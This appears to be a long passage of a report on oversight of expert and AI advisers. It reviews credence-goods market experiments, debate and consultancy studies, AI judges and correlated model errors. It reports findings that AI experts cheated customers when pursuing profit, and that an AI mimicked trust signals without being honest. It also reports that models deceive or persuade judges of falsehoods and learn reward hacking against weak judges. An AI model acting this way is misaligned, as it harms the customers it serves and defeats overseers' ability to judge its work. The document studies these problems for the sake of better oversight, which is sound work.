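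Some experts overtreated customers even when mark-ups were equal. At prices of 4 and 8, the expert earns 2 from either treatment. A customer with a small problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment and only 2 from the expensive one, yet experts chose the expensive one for 38% of these customers. Dulleck et al. think that some experts disliked earning less than their customers, and that overtreatment let them equalize earnings without losing any money. Under liability, this motive gives experts no reason to overtreat. An expert who already charges the higher price would pay 4 more to do so, and the customer would be no worse off.

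Equal mark-ups are fragile because they only make the expert indifferent between treatments. Any slight preference, including one that an AI agent picked up in training, can then decide which treatment the expert chooses.

Competition lowered prices by about two units and brought in more customers, but it didn't make experts more honest. In a later laboratory experiment, *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) found significantly more fraud when experts competed on price than when prices were fixed.

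Reputation also did little. In markets without rules, letting customers recognise experts increased trade and reduced the rate of overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same. Dulleck et al. contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation helped a lot. In those experiments, customers always found out when a seller had cheated them. With a credence good, some cheating goes unnoticed, so bad experts keep better reputations than they deserve.

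### A patient who needed no filling

Overtreatment was rare in the laboratory, partly because few experts posted prices that made it profitable. Dulleck et al. note that in medicine someone other than the expert often sets the prices, and that insured patients have less reason to worry about unnecessary treatment.

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, measured overtreatment by sending one test patient to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. The patient had decay that had not gone beyond the enamel, which should not be filled according to the Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the researchers. Every dentist examined the same mouth and saw the same X-ray, and 50 of them (28%) recommended unnecessary treatment. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs. Each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they proposed filling at least 13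 different teeth.

With that much disagreement, some of the dentists may have been mistaken, not dishonest. But money seems to have mattered too. The chance of unnecessary treatment was more than one percentage point lower for each extra day of waiting time for the next appointment, as we would expect if dentists with free appointments look for ways to fill them. Dentists who displayed their price level, as Swiss rules require, also recommended less unnecessary treatment than the 60% who didn't. These are correlations, so other differences between the practices could explain them. The study also didn't measure undertreatment, because it would have been unethical to leave a patient without necessary care.

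On some visits, the patient said that they had uploaded the X-ray to a website where dentists give opinions, and that they were curious to compare the answers. This had no significant effect on the recommendations.

### Second opinions in the laboratory and in the repair shop

*Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which experts overtreated significantly less when customers could pay to consult another expert. When searching cost less, customers bought more second opinions, but overtreatment didn't fall any further. The market as a whole became more efficient only when the search cost was low.

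Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), in *On the value of second opinions*, tested the idea in 103 German computer repair shops. They destroyed both memory modules in otherwise perfect computers worth about 750 euros each, and sent students to have the computers repaired. Some students mentioned no other opinion. Others said that another shop had either found a hardware problem, which was true but vague, or called the computer irreparable, which was wrong.

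| What the customer said about another shop | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 of 33 (76%) | €189 |
| It had found a hardware problem | 23 of 34 (68%) | €212 |
| It had called the computer irreparable | 27 of 34 (79%) | €242 |

The differences in repair rates are small enough to be due to chance. Prices were about 20% higher when the customer mentioned another opinion, a statistically significant difference. Bindra and colleagues suggest two explanations. A shop may assume that someone who has already been elsewhere will accept the next offer rather than try a third shop. Or a customer who repeats a wrong diagnosis may look inexperienced and easy to overcharge.

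These results don't really contradict the laboratory ones, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Mimra and colleagues compared markets in which customers could get a second opinion with markets in which they couldn't. In the repair study, every customer could go to another shop, and the shops knew it, so their ordinary prices may already have reflected that threat. The study varied only what the customer revealed. A customer who says "I have already been somewhere else" may be telling the shop that their search is nearly over. The same applies to the dentists, whose patients could always go elsewhere.

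The cause of the bad service also differed. In the laboratory market, experts learned the customer's problem without effort, so overtreatment was a deliberate choice that a threat could discourage. In the repair study, the fault was hard to find because technicians had to look up what the computer's beeps meant, and Bindra and colleagues think that most of the failed repairs came from a lack of skill. Fear of losing a customer might make technicians try harder, but it can't quickly give them the skill they lack.

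A second opinion can still help if the customer doesn't mention it. *Reveal it or conceal it* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, used results from the shops that weren't told about another opinion to simulate a customer who visits two shops, tells neither about the other, and picks the cheaper one. This worked better than visiting one shop, while revealing a second opinion worked worse than either. Part of the benefit comes from having two chances. If each shop fails 24% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail only about 6% of the time.

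An overseer can easily use the same strategy by asking a second AI agent without showing it the first one's answer. But the calculation fails if both agents tend to miss the same faults.

### Knowing a little about the problem

Customers can also look up the problem themselves. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, loosened the memory modules in identical laptops and took them to repair shops in five German cities. A technician who opened the laptop would see the fault immediately and only had to push the modules back in. A website that interprets a computer's beeps listed two possible causes, the memory modules (correct) and the main board (wrong). Some customers suggested one of these causes to the shop. Others stated a price limit that matched the likely cost of repairing one or the other.

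| What the customer told the shop | Average price |
|---|---|
| No guess and no limit | €38 |
| The memory may be the problem (correct) | €45 |
| Ask first if it costs more than €50 | €47 |
| The main board may be the problem (wrong) | €85 |
| Ask first if it costs more than €200 | €87 |

One bill for €450 accounts for part of the effect of the wrong guess. Without it, the average falls to €67, still significantly higher than the €38 customers paid when they said nothing. The correct guess didn't save any money. Honest extra work probably doesn't explain the higher prices, since 26 of 30 repair shops in a later survey said a wrong guess would add little or no time to the job. Shops also claimed to have done unrelated and unnecessary work for 22% of the customers who gave the wrong guess or the high limit, compared with 7% of the others.

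A customer can't tell which of the website's two guesses is right, so on average they lose money by mentioning either. An overseer who knows a little about corrosion could be in a similar position when briefing an AI agent. If the overseer mentions a wrong guess, an agent that tends to please its user might build a whole plan around it, even with no financial motive.

Knowledge seems to help more when it is a general rule that applies to every case. Gottschalk and colleagues describe studies by Currie and colleagues in Chinese hospitals, where test patients complained of mild flu-like symptoms. When patients showed they knew about antibiotic misuse, the share who got a prescription fell from 64% to 39%. A dental patient has no such rule for deciding whether a particular shadow on an X-ray needs a filling.

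Online ratings were more useful than self-diagnosis. In a second round of the laptop experiment, at 58 shops in Berlin, shops rated below the median charged an average of €60 for a simple job, while those rated above it charged €43 for the same job. The difference was only just statistically significant, but the first round had shown the same pattern. Customers had mostly rated things they could see, such as friendliness and whether the computer worked again, so these qualities seem to go together with honest billing. This gives some support to using an expert's record on things people can check to judge the things they can't. But the ratings were useful only when the reviews were trustworthy. Among reviews that the rating site Yelp had marked as less reliable, more positive ratings went with higher prices.

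### Markets with AI experts

Erlei repeated the laboratory market with a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each market lasted one round, and experts always competed. Erlei either gave an AI expert no aim or instructed it to maximise its own profit, to care only about fairness between itself and the customer, or to maximise the total gain of both.

The first markets contained only AI agents, with 40 simulations for each combination of rule and aim. No AI customer visited an expert in any of the 320 markets without liability, while every customer did in the markets with it. The experts set their prices too high, and the customers assumed that experts would cheat unless something stopped them. This was true of experts that had no stated aim or were maximising their own profit, which nearly always cheated. But customers also avoided experts that were maximising the total gain, even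 under treatment verifiability, when those experts had posted equal mark-ups and would have treated them honestly.

People trust each other more. When Erlei ran the market with about 300 human experts and 300 human customers, 66% of customers visited an expert when there was no rule. Only about 30% of the experts planned to cheat at least one customer. In the 2011 experiment, experts overcharged 88% of the time when there was no rule. The two experiments differed in their participants and number of rounds, so there is no single human level of honesty to compare AI experts with.

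Human customers were more wary of AI experts that were maximising profit. Without any rule, between 44% and 50% visited one. The market then produced 37% or 38% of the highest possible income, compared with 61% when the experts were human. (A market with no trade would produce 27%, because each customer still gets 1.6.) Even so, the four experts in a market together earned between 5.2 and 10 when they were AI, compared with 3.2 when they were human, while their customers' total income was 3.6 or less, compared with 7.4. A business could therefore profit from replacing its human experts with an AI system even if this made the market as a whole worse off. With liability, AI and human experts produced about the same total income.

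In one version of the experiment, the AI expert also received 300 records of choices from the human market. Under treatment verifiability, it then posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave both treatments the same mark-up. Customers visited it as often as they visited human experts. It gave all of them the cheap treatment, although it gained nothing from this. The human data had led the AI expert to copy a price list that customers take as a sign of honesty, but the expert wasn't honest. An overseer should therefore be careful with any sign of good faith that an AI agent could have learned from examples.

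Erlei then let human experts delegate their decisions to the AI, and most did. Some experts could also choose the AI's aim, and the most popular choices were maximising the expert's own profit and maximising the total gain.

| Markets without any rule | Customers told the AI's aim | Customers not told |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts choose the AI's aim | 74% of possible income | 52% |
| The AI always maximises the expert's profit | 52% | 51% |

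Disclosure raised income only when experts could choose an aim that customers would like. Customers then moved from the selfish AI experts, whose share fell from 53% to 11%, to those maximising the total gain, whose share rose from 20% to 58%. The improvement, from 52% to 74%, was more than half as large as the improvement under liability.

These customers could rely on what they read, however, because the experimenter wrote the AI's instructions, reported them truthfully, and used a model that mostly followed them. An AI company's customers might not have that assurance. The human experts also chose the aims without knowing that customers might see them. If they had known, some might have picked an attractive aim and looked for ways around it. Even an AI that does maximise the total gain doesn't necessarily protect the customer's share. Under liability, AI experts with this aim overcharged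 92% of the time, which left the total gain unchanged.

### Aims and rules in repeated markets

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, as both experts and customers. They simulated 600 markets that lasted one round and 240 that lasted 16 rounds.

In the one-round markets without any rule, customers again avoided all experts except those that aimed to maximise the total gain. Those experts attracted nearly every customer but set prices so low that they lost money. With liability, every customer traded, whatever the experts' aim.

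Over 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most customers came back. But the customers looked at price levels and ignored the mark-ups, which they could have used to predict what the expert was likely to do. They kept visiting experts that cheated them. The table compares these markets with the 2011 human markets, all with competition but without reputation.

| Experts | Undertreatment, no rule | Gains realised, no rule | Undertreatment, treatment verifiability | Gains realised, treatment verifiability |
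|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (2011) | 73% | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| AI, no stated aim | 100% | 47% | 100% | 9% |
| AI, own profit | 100% | 50% | 97% | 20% |
| AI, fairness | 2% | 89% | 0% | 75% |
| AI, total gain | 6% | 87% | 3% | 95% |

One sentence about the AI expert's aim moved undertreatment from nearly every case to almost none. Whether customers could verify their treatment made little difference. Human experts' rate of undertreatment fell in between because only some of them were honest. Copies of one AI model with the same instructions behaved almost identically. This makes the risk greater for an overseer, because an AI model with a bad aim may fail every customer in the same way, whereas a mixed population of human experts will include some honest ones.

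The figures for gains need more caution. Human experts received 1.6 for not trading and the AI experts didn't, so their rows aren't strictly comparable. If every customer gets the cheap treatment and half of them have the big problem, a market should realise at most about a third of the possible gains, but the reported figures for AI experts with no stated aim are 47% and 9%. The most likely explanation is that small problems happened to be more common in one set of markets than in the other. The figures are therefore weak evidence for Erlei and Meub's conclusion that treatment verifiability can make AI markets worse. The undertreatment rates don't have this flaw.

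Erlei and Meub conclude that experts' social preferences, meaning how much they care about the other party's outcome, mainly determine how well such markets work. The evidence supports ranking social preferences above treatment verifiability and reputation, but not above liability, which the researchers left out of the 16-round markets on the grounds that it had already solved the problem in one round.

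Experts aiming for fairness or total gain also earned little. Without any rule, experts maximising the total gain lost about 0.8 per round on average, so someone would have to subsidise them. Both AI studies used models that are now at least a year old. Newer models may understand mark-ups better, as customers or as experts, but that would not necessarily make a selfish expert more honest.

### Somebody knew the right treatment

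In all of these studies, somebody outside the market knew what the customer needed. In the laboratory and the simulations, a computer assigned the problems. The repair researchers had themselves damaged the computers, and the dental researchers had guidelines and four advising dentists. Every study therefore belongs to case 1, in which a domain peer can judge the work. Without the guidelines and advisers, Gottschalk and colleagues would have known only that 50 dentists wanted to treat the patient and 130 didn't, so they could have reported that the dentists disagreed but not a rate of overtreatment.

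The strong results for liability depend on the same knowledge. The rules of the game prevented experts from giving the cheap treatment to a customer with a big problem. Nobody had to prove afterwards that a treatment had failed, as a water utility would have to, and no expert could dispute the failure or go bankrupt first. The experiments are good evidence that liability changes experts' behaviour when enforcement is perfect, but they don't show how well it works when enforcement is slow or uncertain.

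Overseers can also secretly plant known faults to test an agent. A utility could give the agent a water analysis with a deliberate error and see whether it reports the error. In case 2, the closest equivalent is an old failure that specialists now understand, such as the lead in Washington's water, with the details changed. An agent that has read about Washington might pass only because it recognises the failure.

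## Experiments in which laypeople judge the arguments of AI advisers

Besides testing the agent with planted faults, researchers can test the overseer with questions whose answers are known. Since 2022, they have used such questions to measure how well people, or weaker AI models, can judge advisers who know more than they do.

Most of these experiments have the same design. The experimenter picks a question with two possible answers and knows which one is right. The judge doesn't know and can't easily find out, either because the subject is unfamiliar or because the experimenter has withheld a text that would settle the question. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer the experimenter has assigned, which is right half the time. The judge reads the arguments, sometimes asks questions, and picks an answer. Some experimenters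 also ask the judge for an answer beforehand, to measure the effect of the arguments.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of consultancy to represent the worst case of an AI system that has learned to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is. If a judge always believes the consultant, the judge will be right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

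In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an unreliable AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Michael and colleagues then recruited human debaters, most of them from a university debating team, to argue about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, but there was no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 was the adviser. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters on the same kind of task, and their human judges were right 88% of the time. Stronger consultants, however, made judges less accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covers more kinds of question, with weaker AI models as judges, and reports that more skilled debaters improved accuracy only a little.

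### Debates about COVID-19 and unfamiliar technologies

An overseer may well have prior opinions about drinking water, unlike a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore chose a subject on which people already disagreed. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

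Consultancy changed overall accuracy only slightly, but many judges switched from wrong answers to right ones or the reverse. A consultant arguing for the truth persuaded 75% of the judges who had disagreed with it, while one arguing for a falsehood persuaded 51%. More judges started out right than wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Truth had some advantage even with a single adviser, but judges couldn't tell whether theirs was truthful. This hurt people with mainstream views most, and their accuracy fell from 63% to 56%. They gave up a right answer in 23% of their consultancies, compared with 9% of their debates.

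Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, though still poor. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25.

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, which would consist of organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They recruited 507 people for one session each. The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and made three short speeches each. Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

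The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because these judges started below 50%. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Tossing a coin would also have improved their score, and would produce at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time. A second group strengthens the evidence. These people, apparently 127 of them, read a debate and answered before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. The two groups' combined accuracy rose from 47% to 61%, which is hard to explain by luck.

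The discussion afterwards added nothing, but voting seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers into group verdicts, a vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 65.3% of the time. This fits Voudouris's suggestion that juries could correct some errors of individual judges. But the votes reuse answers from the same two groups, so they aren't independent confirmation that debate works.

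| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues): consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Unfamiliar technologies (Carro and colleagues): consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Unfamiliar technologies: debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar technologies: debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Unfamiliar technologies: debate, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

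An overseer could also act only on verdicts that the judge feels sure of. In the technology debates, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 28% of the verdicts and hardly improved accuracy, so even these judges were wrong about a quarter of the time. In the COVID-19 study, overconfidence was worst among people who claimed to be more than 80% sure.

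Debaters can also win judges over without having the better case. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical manipulation moved the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side it favoured, whether or not that side was right.

### Advisers who are usually right

Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time. A real AI agent is usually right far more often, so an overseer who accepts its answers may do better than one who tries to judge them.

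*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in this more realistic position. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could talk to an OpenAI model from 2023, which they knew was usually but not always right. It was right on three of each person's four questions. Talking to it raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall.

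The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. All of them saw the AI model's answer and its argument, and half also received a list of questions from the model to guide their research. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, which may partly explain why the list didn't improve accuracy. Ten other people who used a search engine and no AI also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study. A group of ten is too small to show that the AI was useless, but the result suggests that the freelancers got little from it that they couldn't have found themselves.

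The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. Someone who finds support for one claim in an argument may grow more confident in the conclusion, even though the mistake is in another claim. An overseer who has just read an agent's long plan runs the same risk, since most of the plan's claims may well be true. A water utility could reduce this risk by having its staff judge a debate about the new disinfectant before they learn which side the agent favours.

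Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the more hopeful results from 2022. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that much of the benefit came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't, so it would help little with an agent that is expert in every field.

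Debate can still be useful with a very good agent if the overseer rechecks the answers that judges reject instead of treating their verdicts as final. Judges who reject the agent's answer will usually be wrong, like a user who disagrees with a more reliable AI system, but the answers they reject are still the ones that most deserve another check. This method will miss more errors if judges do worse on the questions the agent gets wrong than on other questions. That seems likely, because the agent's mistakes probably include many of its most convincing false answers.

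Another way to decide what people should check is to use the AI system's own confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them and individual people on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of the human checkers was right on 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

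Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. The table shows the results for three of them.

| Help for the human checker | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
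| Two opposing AI arguments, as in a one-turn debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Evidence shown on its own was the only kind of help that significantly improved the checkers' overall accuracy, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual checkers. With this help and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%. In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at the task, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning now made them less accurate. An overseer would therefore have to keep testing whether a given kind of help still works.

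### AI models as judges

The freelancers in the second confirmation-bias study earned $17.50 per question. At that price, people could check only a small part of what AI agents produce, so there is strong interest in using weaker, trusted AI models to judge stronger ones.

In the technology debates, AI judges gained much less than people did. After reading debates, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and Google's small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72% to 48%. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Carro and colleagues point out that the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debaters and could still be talked out of what they knew. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of claims correctly, about the same as people. When told to take on the background and beliefs of one of the human judges, it reached 78.5%.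 However, the debaters were also GPT-4o, so this did not test a weaker model judging a stronger one.

Panels of AI judges didn't reliably help either, and seven judges did no better than three. Carro and colleagues gave each judge a true or a false general belief about the topic, then let the panel discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, 17% of the outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up a right answer, while only 9% of those with the false belief switched to one. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11% and 28%. An overseer who can't consult people should at least avoid panels of identical models.

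In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps an AI judge. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Unlike the debaters in most other experiments, neither copy had to defend an answer it believed to be false. The second copy's criticism improved the judge's score in three of the five pairs of models tested, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, and made no difference in the other two.

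Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairs that didn't benefit, the judge did its own checking in at least two thirds of the verdicts reviewed when it heard only from the model that had solved the problem, but in less than a third when it also heard from a critic. It seems to have summarised the critic's view instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

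If the same conditions apply to people, a lay overseer will easily meet the first, because almost any capable AI critic knows more about corrosion than the overseer does. The second is much harder to meet, because a layperson can check that a regulation says what the critic claims, but not whether a protective layer will survive inside a pipe. The overseer would need either a specialist or a critic that raises only objections an outsider can test. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism gave almost all the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal didn't change the judges' scores, so an overseer with little time could stop after the first objection.

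Developers also want to use debate during training. If a judge's approval is the only reward, a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. When the judge saw only the solutions, it approved more and more of them while fewer were correct. When the model in training also played a critic attacking the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct answers.

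The critic needed a strict word limit. In early trials without one, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. However, the 150-word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated objection clearly. For example, a warning about lead pipes that involves chemistry, housing and law might not fit.

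These methods are still at the research stage. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Questions without an answer key

Like the market experiments, these experiments all needed an answer key, so they are closest to case 1. After debates on COVID-19 and new technologies, individual lay judges still got between 30% and 42% of the answers wrong. If a domain peer has time to judge the work, the overseer should ask them. Debate is more valuable when peers exist but are too busy to check everything, because it can help the overseer decide which answers to show them.

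The experiments provide much less evidence about case 2, because none of them asked judges about a claim that joined several fields. Carro and colleagues note that their questions were hard because the content was unfamiliar, not because they required many steps of reasoning. The human judges also weighed each debate as a whole. In theory, debate suits case 2 because it can send a single disputed step to the right specialist, but none of these experiments with people tried that. Researchers could test it on an old failure such as the one in Washington, with a chemist, a lawyer and a paediatrician as judges.

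Such a test might well fail because the honest debater misses an important argument or piece of evidence. This happened in 46% of the human debates about science fiction stories in which judges reached the wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues reasonably expect better debaters to make fewer such mistakes, but skill alone wouldn't help two AI debaters who share a blind spot.

Judging was also easier in the story experiments than it is for many real questions, because each story contained the answer and debaters could show the judge quotations that the software guaranteed were genuine. Elasky and colleagues report that the advantage of debate in earlier experiments shrank when judges could read the whole text, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding evidence and not from hearing opposing arguments. The fact-checkers' results support this, since they gained from quotations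 but not from opposing arguments. An overseer should therefore ask debaters for evidence an outsider can confirm, such as a laboratory measurement or the wording of a rule. But there may be no single passage or measurement that settles whether the cheapest legal dose is safe for children in old houses.

No study has tested case 3, because researchers can't score judges' verdicts on an open question until someone finds the answer, which could take years. The usual design also guarantees that one of the two answers is right, but on an open question both may be wrong. For example, if one AI debater says that a new compound will break down within a day, the other says within a month, and it never does, a judge who picked the better argument would still be wrong.

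## Measurements of shared errors among AI models and of pooled judgments from specialists

An overseer can ask a second AI model the same question within minutes and at almost no cost. The second answer adds little if the two models make the same mistakes, as with Goldman's experts who repeat each other. Researchers have measured this overlap by giving many models the same questions, with known answers, and comparing their mistakes.

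### How often two models make the same mistake

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly would agree on just over 81% of them even if their mistakes had nothing to do with each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

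(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The similarity measure CAPA is 0 for models whose mistakes are unrelated and 1 for models that always answer alike. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are identical, and the measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 openly available models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

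Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They took the questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Matches were more common between models from the same company or with the same basic design. They were also more common between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design.

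Faulty answer keys could account for some of this. If the key is wrong on a few questions, every good model will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The effect would be largest for the best models, since these questions make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Faulty keys seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern, which appears in several sets of questions.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given, and underrates more accurate models, because it rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong. Goel and colleagues compared 9 judges with 39 models and found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models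 marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%, so an overseer who relied on this judge to choose between them would have picked the worse model.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

A short formula turns the correlation between errors into a number of independent opinions. Suppose n advisers each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent advisers would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

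m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965 for survey samples. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The formula assumes that every pair of advisers is equally correlated. *On the Wisdom of Crowds of Economists* reports that this assumption fits professional economists' errors in forecasting growth and inflation almost perfectly.

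| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 advisers | Worth of 10 advisers | Worth of any number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last column is 1/r. Once advisers share many of their errors, hiring more of them soon stops helping.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation in the table. Spiro asked three older models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.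 Spiro gives 1.3, which is the value for an unlimited number of such models. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts does not remove this shared bias.

Spiro compares this with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research on other questions. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Spiro defines a forecast's error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Two perfect forecasters will both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, so their errors will be identical however the coin lands. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from uncertainty about the future, which human forecasters also face.

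Kohli's comparison is closer, because people and models did the same task. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Across this task and two similar ones, the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. Ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between their errors, against 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, so a mistake that most of them shared didn't count.

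Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two replies in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

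To see what this means for an overseer, suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors have the same correlation of 0.56.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are wrong | 1% | 6% |
| The models disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Share of the first model's mistakes that disagreement exposes | 90% | 40% |

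The second model is still useful, because when the two disagree, the first is wrong half the time. But when they agree, the chance of a mistake falls only from 10% to 6.6%, while an overseer who assumed the models were independent would expect it to fall to 1.2%. Larger panels can mislead in the same way. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. When at least one model dissented, the panel was wrong 37% of the time, so disagreement was a useful warning there too.

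### Whether voting or a different supplier helps

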